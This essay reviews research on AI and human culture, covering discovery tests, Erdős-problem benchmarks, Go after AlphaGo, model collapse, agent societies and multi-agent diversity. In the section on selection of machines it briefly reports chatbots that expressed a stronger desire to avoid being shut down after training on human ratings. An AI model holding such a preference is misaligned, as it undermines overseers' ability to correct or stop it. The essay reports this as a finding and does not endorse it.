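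Suppose a woman puts objects A and B on the machine together and it lights up. A or B might have been enough alone, or the machine might need both. If she then tries each by itself and nothing happens, she knows that A and B are the nexioms and that the rule is conjunctive. That takes three tests if she starts with the right pair. But under a conjunctive rule, every test of a single object fails, so she may need many tests before the machine lights up.

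The study recruited 306 adults. Of these, 102 ran their own tests, half with each rule. Six language models played the same game, with 24 runs for each rule. A player had to identify both the exact set of nexioms and the rule.

| | Conjunctive rule | Disjunctive rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults running their own tests | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
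| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

On the harder, conjunctive rule, GPT-5 was right in 92% of its runs and the adults were right 67% of the time. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models remained below the "top humans", but they defined this group as the participants with perfect accuracy, so no model could have beaten it on accuracy. Counting only GPT-5's 22 successful runs would give it a perfect score too. The top humans needed fewer tests, 8.5 on average compared with 10.4 in GPT-5's successful runs, but there were only six top humans for each rule.

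GPT-5's lead over the average adult is less certain than it looks from the percentages. Its 24 runs were six set-ups repeated four times each, at the setting that makes a model's answers vary least. They therefore provide less information than 24 different people would. Five of the six models also did worse than the adults on the conjunctive rule, so being able to run tests isn't enough.

Of the remaining adults, 102 watched the tests that another participant had run, and another 102 proposed their own tests but saw the results of someone else's. On the conjunctive rule, 69% of the people who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched and 12% of those who saw results that didn't match their proposals. This supports Gopnik's view that people learn causes by acting and seeing what their own actions do. But GPT-5 could also learn this way once it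 had a machine to act on, which counts against her expectation that language models would be poor at finding new causal relations.

Players of this game eventually got to choose between two listed rules, whereas a scientist may have to think of a rule that nobody has listed. Alderete and colleagues at the company Amigo AI tried to test whether a model could do this by changing the rule partway through a game. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a structured plan for exploring, along with monitors that checked for signs that the model's assumptions no longer held. One monitor detected when a rule that used to work had stopped working and prompted the model to investigate, so people had built in the possibility of a rule change beforehand. The plan and monitors helped overall, but they brought no reliable benefit when the order of the objects mattered or when the machine worked only some of the time.

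### Noticing that a tool is possible

In the teapot test, the question itself told everyone to look for a tool. A person who invents one usually has to notice the opportunity herself. Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *LOMEKWI*, a small preprint from July that takes its name from the site of the earliest documented tool use, tried to measure this separately. They split an agent's chance of success into parts:

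S = CRE + G

- S, success, is the probability that the agent completes the task.
- C, curiosity, is the probability that it gathers the ingredients for a tool.
- R, recognition, is the probability that it builds the tool once it has them.
- E, efficiency, is the probability that it completes the task once it has built the tool.
- G, for "grind", is the probability that it completes the task without building the tool.

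To succeed with the tool, an agent has to gather the parts, build the tool and use it well, so the formula multiplies the probabilities of those three steps. It then adds the probability of succeeding without the tool, by brute force.

The formula shows how a single success rate can hide a change in behaviour. A hypothetical agent with C = 0.8, R = 0.5, E = 0.9 and G = 0.3 succeeds 66% of the time. A larger one with C = 0.9, R = 0.2, E = 0.9 and G = 0.65 succeeds 81% of the time, although it is much less likely to build the tool when it could.

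Something like this happened in their first game, in which an agent had to open about ten locked doors. Examining a door produced a random key and a fragment of some material. The agent could keep examining doors until it had every key. For ten doors, this takes about 39 actions on average, including opening the doors, and the agent had a budget of 47. Alternatively, it could discover that two kinds of fragment combine into a machine that supplies the key to any door. Larger models generally opened all the doors more often, but recognition fell. Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

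A second task gave models a long-division problem and a set of unlabelled tools, one of which would return the answer. In the Qwen3.5 family, the smallest model found that tool 29% of the time and the largest 2%, while their overall success rates were 46% and 88%. The largest model usually did the division itself, which is sensible for a model that can divide and doesn't know what the tools do. When the instructions added that exactly one tool could solve the problem, it found the tool 60% of the time, so it could search for a tool but usually didn't without that hint.

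The largest model in the older Qwen3 family solved none of the problems by hand, yet it found the tool only 6% of the time without the hint, compared with 85% with it. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues suspect that recognition may recover in still larger models. Their data come from two artificial tasks, with only 20 games for each version of the first, which is too little to establish a general law. But the researchers do identify a way a capable system could miss discoveries, by sticking to a method it already has.

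### Problems nobody had solved

Mathematics offers a harder test because an open problem has no published solution to copy, but people can mistake finding an old answer for discovering a new one. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But as The Decoder reported, the model had only found solutions that people had already published.

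In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI released a benchmark that makes this mistake much less likely. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes its 68 problems, which no one had solved by August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them because they seemed important and difficult. A model must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies every step. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access but could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

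OpenAI's Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other leading models solved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five. The 172 attempts at problems outside those five all failed. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all the attempts.

One of the five was Erdős's first serious problem, which dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, there is a set whose largest number is below that fraction of 2^n. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the argument builds the sets from a sequence of matrices, and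 that Bloom found it more natural to restate it in terms of lattices.

The next month, OpenAI published far more. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an unreleased model wrote the manuscripts after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results, including a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in computer science. OpenAI had consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about the release, but the panel hadn't endorsed the findings. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that most results came from one fixed procedure, though a few of the most prominent did not.

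Some of the manuscripts have been checked much more thoroughly than others. On October 7, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results in the remaining 719 had a Lean version. The rest depend on human reviewers, who may need months or years to check them.

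Even when Lean has verified a proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about an earlier batch of OpenAI results. Epoch AI's problems help with both, because Bloom had chosen them for their importance before the October release and had reviewed the statements that Epoch's software translated into Lean. By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many through OpenAI's release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Errors in some of the other manuscripts wouldn't invalidate the results that have passed a proper check.

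### Where the new results come from

A system can reach a new result by recombining known ideas, by searching through possible solutions and checking them, or by learning from interacting with the world. A single discovery may involve all three, but they depend on human culture in different ways.

Recombination is the kind of discovery that depends most on existing human culture. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine reported that the disproof drew on a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and that related techniques helped solve other important problems within days. The model combined ideas that people had developed in a way that was new and useful.

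Adamczewski and Bloom warn that it can be hard to tell a significant new idea from repackaged existing work, since a small change to a known method may solve even a famous problem. Their warning is a good reason not to treat every solved problem as a sign of genius, but it doesn't show that the models were only imitating. Most human inventions are recombinations too, according to Henrich and Muthukrishna.

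Recombination makes it harder to assign credit. When OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, Scientific American reported that the model had used "forcing", an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, alleged that OpenAI had heard about progress he and a colleague had made and had adopted the same method. Even if his allegation is false, people had developed the approach before the model used it.

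Searching with a checker adds something that isn't in the training text. When Astra writes a faulty step, Lean rejects it, and Astra can try another. Its two benchmark solutions took 15 and 16 hours of this. AlphaGo's move 37 in Go also came from combining search with a clear test of success. But this method needs a checker, and nobody has a program that can check whether a historical explanation is true or a research question is worth asking.

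Formal checking can also come after the discovery. The unit-distance disproof was an 18-page argument in ordinary mathematical language, and a separate effort later turned it into 1.2 million lines of Lean. So a model can sometimes find a correct argument without a program checking each step along the way, though people or software still have to check the result.

Yiu and colleagues were mainly concerned with learning from the world, and there is little evidence that systems trained on human culture can make discoveries this way. A player in the nexiom study learns something true that no text contains, but only about a simulated machine with four objects. If people make the observations in a laboratory and a model only works from their findings, a discovery is weak evidence that the model could have made it by itself.

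### Which version of the prediction failed?

The strong claim that AI systems built from human culture can't add to it or improve on it has failed. Astra solved Erdős's first problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades, and the answer contradicts what Erdős believed. A defender of the claim could object that Astra only derived what already followed from known axioms, but that objection would also rule out innovation by human mathematicians.

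She would do better to reply that Astra isn't the kind of system the prediction was about. In 2023, Yiu and colleagues wrote about models trained to predict text and images, usually with some further training on human ratings. They treated reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and learns from the results, as a potential way to find out the truth, and allowed that it could produce limited novelty. Developers have since trained language models on tasks with checkable results and given them tools. The successes of 2026 are therefore compatible with the narrower claim that predicting human text isn't enough by itself, but they don't confirm it. To test that claim, researchers would have to give one model the same open problems and tools before and after its training on results.

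Gopnik's own criterion is that a system explores the external world by itself and changes its mind because of what it finds. This remains largely untested, as does the ability to decide what to investigate. Bloom chose the Erdős problems, OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems behind its manuscripts, and Samiei's team built the nexiom machine. Adamczewski and Bloom note that Erdős was celebrated as much for his questions as for his theorems, and that in much of research mathematics, finding the right question is the harder part. Their benchmark can't measure that ability because it gives the model the question.

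## What happens to culture when AI systems take part in it?

A proof that Astra finds becomes part of culture once mathematicians read it, teach it and build on it. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines machine culture as "culture mediated or generated by machines", where culture is information that people acquire from others and that can affect what they do. A shopping site mediates culture when it recommends a novel, and a program generates culture when it invents an opening in a board game.

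Brinkmann, Joseph Henrich and colleagues divide cultural evolution into variation (the different ideas in circulation), transmission (how people pass them on) and selection (why some become more common). In Europe between 1300 and 1600, gunpowder and other Chinese inventions added variation, the printing press changed transmission, and the Renaissance changed selection by changing what people admired. They argue that intelligent machines are now changing all three processes. A printing press or a television transmitter only spreads what people have written and editors have chosen.

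### Go after move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of its five games against the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game put a stone nearer the centre than players were traditionally advised to play that early in the game. AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a person would play there.

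AlphaGo learned first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. In three days it played 4.9 million games against itself, rediscovered human strategies and went beyond them.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to compare each player's chance of winning after the move she played with her chance after the program's preferred move. By this measure, human decisions barely improved until 2016, then improved suddenly. The researchers measured novelty by finding where each game first departed from every earlier sequence on record. After AlphaGo, players departed from earlier sequences sooner and more often, and their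 novel moves tended to be better than before.

Players could have achieved some of this by memorising the program's moves. But Brinkmann and colleagues report that people also began to play moves that differed from both older human moves and AlphaGo's. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures how strongly the parts of a position depend on one another. Since AI arrived, professionals have maintained more tightly linked positions than their predecessors did, which would be hard to do just by memorising openings.

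At the same time, play became less varied in at least one respect. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied the standard patterns of play in the corners of the Go board, which players had refined over centuries so that neither side comes out ahead. Using nearly 70,000 professional games, it compared the first eight alternating moves in each corner before and after February 2017, when the public first got a superhuman Go program.

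| | Before the release | After the release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the pattern that became the most popular | About 0% | Up to 18.7% |
| Combined share of the four most common patterns | 8–13% | Up to 37% |
| Chance that two randomly chosen patterns are the same | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 20 |

The best players converged most. In 2021, ten patterns made up 67% of those started by the top tenth of players and 53% of those started by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that it takes skill to learn from a program that rates moves without explaining them. Players spent less time on these patterns and more on the later game, which they can't prepare for with a program, so some of the variety may have moved there.

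AI's effect looks smaller in a longer record. *Opening strategies in the Game of Go from feudalism to superhuman AI* covers more than 118,000 games over four centuries. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, report that AI caused only a modest and short-lived disruption in this record. The variety of openings in professional Go peaked in the early 1980s and was already falling before AI arrived, as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. But the share of the top four corner patterns tripled soon after 2017. The slow merging of groups can't easily explain that change, so AI probably caused most of it.

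Even Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player, plays the AI program's preferred move only a little over 37% of the time, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*.

### Can people keep what a machine has discovered?

Unlike a printed book, which gives every reader the same words, a chatbot composes a new answer each time and can explain it in simpler terms when asked. This makes it more like a teacher than a book, but it can also change what it passes on. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which language models retelling stories favoured social and negative information over other kinds, much as people do.

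People already use language models for much public writing. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, cite estimates that writers used them for at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024 and for about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases by late that year. One preprint found that words typical of chatbots have become more common in unscripted speech. These findings are based on wording, though, and a scientist who has a chatbot polish her abstract is still passing on her own idea.

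It is harder to show that people can learn from a machine something that none of them knew. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* with 1,155 people and a puzzle. Each player made ten moves through a network of 12 stations, and each link added or subtracted points. A player who always took the best available link could earn at most 2,000 points. A better strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points to reach links worth 400 points each. The other seven moves could then bring the total to 2,650.

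The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines, small neural networks that had learned the puzzle by trial and error. All the later players were human. Each saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They then watched and repeated that player's moves on four puzzle networks, without knowing whether the player was a machine. Nobody saw the same puzzle network twice, so players had to learn a strategy and not just a route.

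In the populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In nine of the 15 populations with machines, people in every later generation used it, even the last, which was four steps removed from the machines. In the other six, people learned the strategy but it died out. About 30% to 50% of the people in each later generation of the populations with machines could describe the strategy in writing, so many of them understood it and weren't just repeating moves.

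Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery can last in a human population under three conditions:

- **It is hard for people to find.** In pilot tests, people discovered the simple strategies without any help from machines.
- **People can learn it and pass it on.** Strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves were too difficult for the participants.
- **People can see that it works.** In the first generation after the machines, 90% of players chose to learn from a machine because its score was higher. In a computer simulation, the benefit of adding machines disappeared when learners copied someone at random.

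AlphaFold doesn't meet the second condition, because biologists haven't learned to predict protein shapes as well without it. A safer way to process cassava, if a machine invented one, would have trouble meeting the third, because cooks can't see a score. The researchers designed their puzzle to meet all three conditions, so their result of nine populations out of 15 isn't an estimate of how often machine discoveries last outside the laboratory.

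### Selection by machines and of machines

A recommender system chooses items for each user separately and adjusts to what that user does next, whereas a newspaper editor chooses one set of stories for all her readers. One common method, collaborative filtering, matches users with similar histories. If two customers have bought the same film and album, and one also bought a certain book, the system suggests that book to the other.

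Other systems suggest whom to follow, which changes whom a user learns from. On Twitter, now X, such suggestions mainly helped accounts that were already the most popular. Recommendations can also mislead people about what others think. People tend to adopt views that seem common, and Youngblood and colleagues point out that a system can make a rare view seem common by showing it repeatedly.

It is hard to measure how much of this the systems cause, because they both respond to users and influence them. A study of Artbreeder, a website where people use AI to remix one another's pictures, followed 130,882 chains of remixes. Users preferred to remix simpler and less novel pictures, although the more novel ones led to more popular remixes. Over time, the chains drifted towards certain themes. The software made some pictures easier to produce than others, but users chose which ones to develop.

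People also select among chatbots for price, convenience or helpfulness, and developers train them on the preferences of human raters. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, propose studying this training as cultural selection on AI. Such selection may produce traits the developer didn't intend. Brinkmann and colleagues cite chatbots that expressed stronger political views, and a stronger desire to avoid being shut down, after training on human ratings. They also worry that people will prefer models that tell them believable myths.

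### Better work that is more alike

Youngblood and colleagues think much of the disagreement about AI and creativity comes from confusing novelty with diversity. A single story can be novel if it differs from earlier stories, but only a collection can be diverse. Suppose ten writers ask the same chatbot for help and it gives each of them a talking lighthouse. Each story may be more novel than the one its author would have written alone, but the collection isn't very diverse because all ten are about talking lighthouses.

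Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that readers rated stories as more creative when the writers had access to ideas from AI, but those stories were also more similar to one another. In a later brainstorming study, participants had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Every idea from people working without help was unique, whereas 94% of the ideas from people who used ChatGPT shared concepts with others. Nine participants independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

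Another study found that each person's ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with a different tool, but ideas across the whole group became more alike because everyone was drawing on the same source. Ideas also converged in Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups, but a popular chatbot can have this effect on people who have never met. Because the models have a cultural slant, they may also draw people towards a particular culture. In a 2025 study by Agarwal and colleagues, AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles.

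But most of these experiments compare separate pieces of work, so they can't show what happens when people and models respond to one another over time. When groups passed stories on, AI-only groups started with the most varied stories, but mixed groups overtook them after several generations. The AI agents kept little of the stories they received, while people preserved characters and plots that the next participant could develop. In a different task, chains in which people and models took turns did better than chains of only people or only models.

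The claim that AI improves individual work also has exceptions. By 2025, more than half of new books had been written with AI help, and the number of new releases on Amazon had roughly tripled. Their average quality fell, but readers still had more moderately good books to choose from, and one estimate put the gain to readers at about 7%. The book market differs from an experiment, where every participant writes a story with or without help, because AI also adds books that nobody would otherwise have written, and many of them are bad.

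### When models learn from models

Much of this writing will end up in the training data of later models. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that training models indiscriminately on machine output makes the rarer parts of the original data disappear, a problem known as model collapse. Suppose an older model uses a certain dialect word in one sentence out of 1,000, and a new model is trained only on 1,000 of those sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the word. If so, the new model won't learn it, and neither will any model trained only on the new model's output.

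Alemohammad and colleagues found that quality or diversity declines when each generation of models gets too little fresh human data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that developers can avoid collapse by adding machine output to the human data instead of replacing that data. The dialect word in the example then becomes rarer as machine text is added, but it can't vanish while the original sentences remain in the collection.

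AlphaGo Zero is a more striking exception, since it learned entirely from its own games and kept improving. The rules of Go determine who won each game, so the program could learn which moves worked. Language models also learn from their own output when developers train them on tasks with checkable results. Machine output is therefore most harmful as training data when nothing outside the model separates good output from bad. But a test of correctness doesn't preserve variety, because a hundred programs can pass it in the same way, much as Go professionals settled on a few strong corner patterns.

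### Culture among AI agents

AI agents can also learn from one another without people in between. Vallinder and Hughes studied this with the donor game, in which players lose units of a resource by giving, but everyone gains if everyone gives. Twelve agents, all running on the same language model, each started with ten units. In every round they met in pairs, and one agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, which received double the amount given. No two agents met more than once, so the recipient couldn't return the favour. Giving could benefit an agent only if others saw its record and gave to it in turn.

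After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents replaced the rest and wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations. The underlying models never changed, so anything that built up over time was in the written strategies.

Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate and got the highest final scores, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. The Claude agents developed increasingly elaborate ways to reward generosity and punish free riders, and some considered how an agent's earlier partners had treated others. GPT-4o agents grew less trusting with each generation. When agents could also spend resources to punish others, only the Claude agents used this to raise their scores further.

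Results also varied between runs of the same model, depending on which strategies the first agents happened to start with. The customs of human societies similarly depend partly on their history. All three models are now old, so their ranking matters less than the finding that similar agents can develop different norms. The experimenters decided which agents survived. In real use, customers and developers would make that choice, and they might keep agents for reasons unrelated to cooperation.

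Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, offered a much less controlled setting. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) studied its first twelve days, in which the site collected 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a harness that keeps an agent's personality and memories in text files. The agent loads these files whenever it starts and can edit them. If it reads a useful idea in another agent's post, it can save the idea and use it later.

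Lewis, a philosopher, found agents using parts of human culture as practical tools. Islamic scholars have traditionally judged a report of the Prophet's words by examining the chain of people who passed it on. Some agents adapted this method to check whether they could trust a new skill or a stored memory. Others used the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same after all its planks are replaced, to work out how an agent could remain the same from one session to the next.

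It isn't clear how much of Moltbook the agents wrote by themselves. A person can write a post and publish it under an agent's name, or tell the agent what to say. Lewis therefore focused on three agents whose activity, recorded to a fraction of a second, ruled out a person operating them directly. Their owners could still have influenced the posts through the files and instructions they gave the agents. We also can't estimate from three selected cases what share of the other posts came from people.

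Even a post that an agent wrote without help isn't necessarily evidence of culture among agents. Two agents that run on the same model may both mention the Ship of Theseus because it was in the model's training text. To show that one learned it from the other, a researcher would have to trace the idea from post to post and show that it changed the behaviour of agents that had read about it. Vallinder and Hughes's experiment is better evidence of cultural transmission, because they knew exactly which strategies each new agent had read.

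### A channel or a participant?

Researchers disagree about whether AI is one more channel through which people pass on culture or a new kind of participant in it, and some hold both views. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes AI as a cultural technology, as does the earlier *Science* paper that James Evans co-wrote. But it also calls a model "a new actor" that rewrites the culture it helps researchers to measure. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 3* says that generative AI is becoming an active "agent" in making culture, and puts "agent" in quotation marks.

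The word "channel" doesn't fit the machines in the puzzle experiment well, because a channel carries something from a sender, and no person had sent the winning strategy. By the last generation of the mixed populations, every player's chain of teachers began with a machine. If a participant is a source of ideas that others learn and pass on, those machines were participants.

However, people still made most of the decisions. Researchers set the goal of the puzzle, and players chose whom to copy. Liapis and Panagopoulos similarly argue that a model's wording becomes a norm only if people and institutions adopt it. If taking part in culture also requires caring which ideas survive, nothing in these studies shows that the machines take part. The donor game came closest to a culture without people, but Vallinder and Hughes gave its agents their goal.

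Culture may become harder to predict as AI systems take part in it. Researchers have used a language model trained on text from one period to forecast which arguments political partisans would make in a later crisis. Guilbeault and colleagues expect such forecasts to become less reliable as more people use language models, because partisans will increasingly get some of their arguments from chatbots.

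## Do groups of AI systems form a collective intelligence of their own?

In the donor game, groups of agents improved over ten generations although the models behind them never changed. Some researchers expect the next big advance in AI to come from groups like these. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that the next leap in intelligence will come from a new kind of social unit, because every earlier leap did, and not from one enormous mind that keeps improving itself until it far surpasses people. They expect it to involve eight billion people and eventually trillions of AI agents. One person may direct many agents, one agent may serve many people, and an agent with a hard problem may copy itself, divide the work among the copies and combine the results.

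### Were the earlier leaps social?

Evans and colleagues start with primates, whose intelligence they say grew with the size of their social groups, not with the difficulty of their habitats. Human language then let knowledge accumulate over generations. Later, writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate people for longer than any one member could. In their account, AI continues this series because language models learn from the record of this social activity.

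The claim about language has good support, since it agrees with the evidence for cumulative culture. The claim about primates fits the argument badly. Evans and colleagues cite the social brain hypothesis for it, which holds that the demands of group life favoured cleverer animals. That would be an improvement in individual brains, and they say such improvements did not drive the earlier leaps.

Their example for bureaucracy is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy. They conclude that the accounting system was "functionally more intelligent than he was". The system could keep track of more grain than he could, but that was its only task, so it would score low on Legg and Hutter's measure, which counts success in many environments.

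History might also look this way even if individual intelligence mattered a great deal. Since the invention of writing, people have been able to reorganise their societies but not redesign their brains, so any rapid progress had to be social. AI developers can train a better model as well as connect more agents. So although the historical cases are good evidence that social organisation can produce large gains, they are only weak evidence that it will produce most of the next ones.

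Evans and colleagues also compare AI with the major transitions in evolution, such as the one from single cells to animals. An animal is a society of cells, but it hunts and flees as one creature. If AI agents followed that path, they could form a group that acts like the single machine Good imagined.

### A debate inside one model

Evans and Agüera y Arcas also co-wrote *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which looks for social interaction inside a single model. The researchers gave 8,262 problems to two language models trained to write out their working before they answer, known as reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B), and to related models without that training.

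The researchers then used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count four behaviours in the working: asking and answering a question, switching to a different approach, setting two approaches in conflict (as in "Wait, that can't be right"), and reconciling them. After adjusting for the length of the working, they found that questions with answers were 35 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1's working than in that of its relative DeepSeek-V3, and changes of approach were 21 points more common.

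Gemini also estimated how many voices took part. To check these estimates, the researchers gave it 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates correlated with the true numbers of speakers at 0.86.

To find out whether conversation improves reasoning, the researchers altered a much smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler patterns called features. One feature became active at expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". They strengthened or suppressed this feature while the model worked on 1,024 Countdown puzzles, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

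| Surprise feature | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- |
| Suppressed | 23.8% |
| Unchanged | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | 54.8% |

In another experiment, the researchers trained a small model on these puzzles and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format, but it also began to question and contradict itself more often. Models that first practised on written dialogues learned faster than models that first practised on monologues. After 40 training steps, the dialogue group solved about 38% of the puzzles, compared with 28% for the monologue group.

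The study's evidence is too limited to support Evans and colleagues' conclusion that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models on hard tasks. The results for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B were correlations, and the researchers intervened only on a small model solving one kind of puzzle. Strengthening the feature also made that model check its results and abandon failing approaches more often. People who say "oh!" while doing a sum have usually noticed a mistake, whether or not they are imagining a conversation. A statistical analysis attributed less than a quarter of the effect to such habits, but it covered only the few that the researchers had measured.

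### Several voices or several minds?

Kim, Lai and colleagues decline to say whether the model's written reasoning is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind's simulation of a discussion. There is good reason to prefer the second description, because all the voices come from the same network and each can use everything the others have written. On Hutchins's ship, by contrast, the sailors on the two sides saw different landmarks, so each could give the plotter information the other lacked.

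Gemini's success with human debates doesn't settle the matter either, because those debates all had at least two speakers. We can't tell from them how many voices it would find in the notes of one person who keeps changing her mind. Kim, Lai and colleagues also cite theorists who think that all individual thought is a conversation a person has learned to hold with herself. If they are right, we should expect a single mind to produce text that reads like a debate.

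The case for several minds would be stronger if each voice kept its own memories and aims from one problem to the next. The study examined voices only within a model's reasoning on a single problem. Its results are better evidence that a model reasons well when it questions itself than that it contains several minds.

### What do copies add?

Separate agents with their own memories and tools are a clearer case of a group. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out that such groups have advantages over human organisations. Agents can exchange information very quickly, and one coordinator can in principle deal with every agent directly, without layers of managers. Agents can also copy a method exactly and keep it in a shared memory that survives when individual agents stop. The disadvantage is that many agents may run on the same model, so they tend to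 have the same ideas.

Henrich's formula for the collective brain shows how these differences might work together. For N learners, it gives the change in skill per generation as −α + β(ε + ln N), where α is the loss in copying and β is the spread of results. Going from 1,000 independent learners to 100,000 adds β ln 100, or about 4.6β, to that change. But if the learners are copies that make identical attempts, no attempt is better than the others, and the extra 99,000 learners add nothing.

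Exact copying can bring α down to zero. If the agents still experiment, so that β stays above zero, 1,000 of them improve by about 7.5β per generation and 100,000 by about 12.1β. A hundred times as many agents therefore progress only about 60% faster. Speed matters more. Agents that finish a generation in a tenth of the time improve ten times as much in a year, provided they can quickly tell which attempt was best. Testing a program may take seconds, but a cassava cook had to wait years for the answer, however fast they worked.

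Two copies of a model can make different attempts, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose each attempt has a part that all the agents share and a part that differs between them. Only the part that differs helps the group find a better attempt, so adding agents still helps, but by less, as if β were smaller.

Correlation does more harm when a group has to average its members' answers because it can't tell which is best. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a standard formula for the number of independent answers that N correlated ones are worth:

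N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two agents' answers, from 0 for independence to 1 for complete agreement. If ρ is 0.5, 30 agents are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and adding more can never bring the total above two. This formula applies to averages, while Henrich's applies to the best of N attempts, so N_eff can't simply replace N in Henrich's formula.

### Teams that talk themselves into agreement

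Bertalanič and Fortuna tested debates among up to 30 copies of small language models. In these debates, each copy answered a question, saw the others' answers and then revised its own. On 724 difficult multiple-choice questions, 30 debating copies gave no more variety of answers than one copy. They had agreed almost completely before seeing one another's answers. On arithmetic problems, the first answers varied more, but debate removed much of the variety. Thirty debating copies gave the equivalent of about 1.8 distinct answers, compared with about six when each copy reconsidered only its own answer.

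Agreement isn't a loss if the agents agree on the right answer, and many agents did correct their mistakes. But Bertalanič and Fortuna also included a placebo, in which agents saw answers to unrelated questions. On the arithmetic problems, the placebo worked about as well as having agents reconsider their own answers, and debate improved on reconsidering by at most three percentage points. They conclude that the benefit usually credited to debate comes from reconsidering. The benefit of the surprise feature in the Countdown experiment could have the same source.

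Teams of different models do better than teams of identical ones. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, found that two varied agents could match or outperform 16 identical ones. Even giving agents different personas raised the accuracy of 16 debating agents on school arithmetic from 83.3% to 88.1%.

Groups of agents have a similar problem on open-ended tasks. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that when groups grew from three agents to seven, the diversity of their ideas per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47. Multiplying by the number of agents gives a total of about 3.1 for three agents and 3.3 for seven, so the four extra agents added very little diversity.

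### Do different models make different mistakes?

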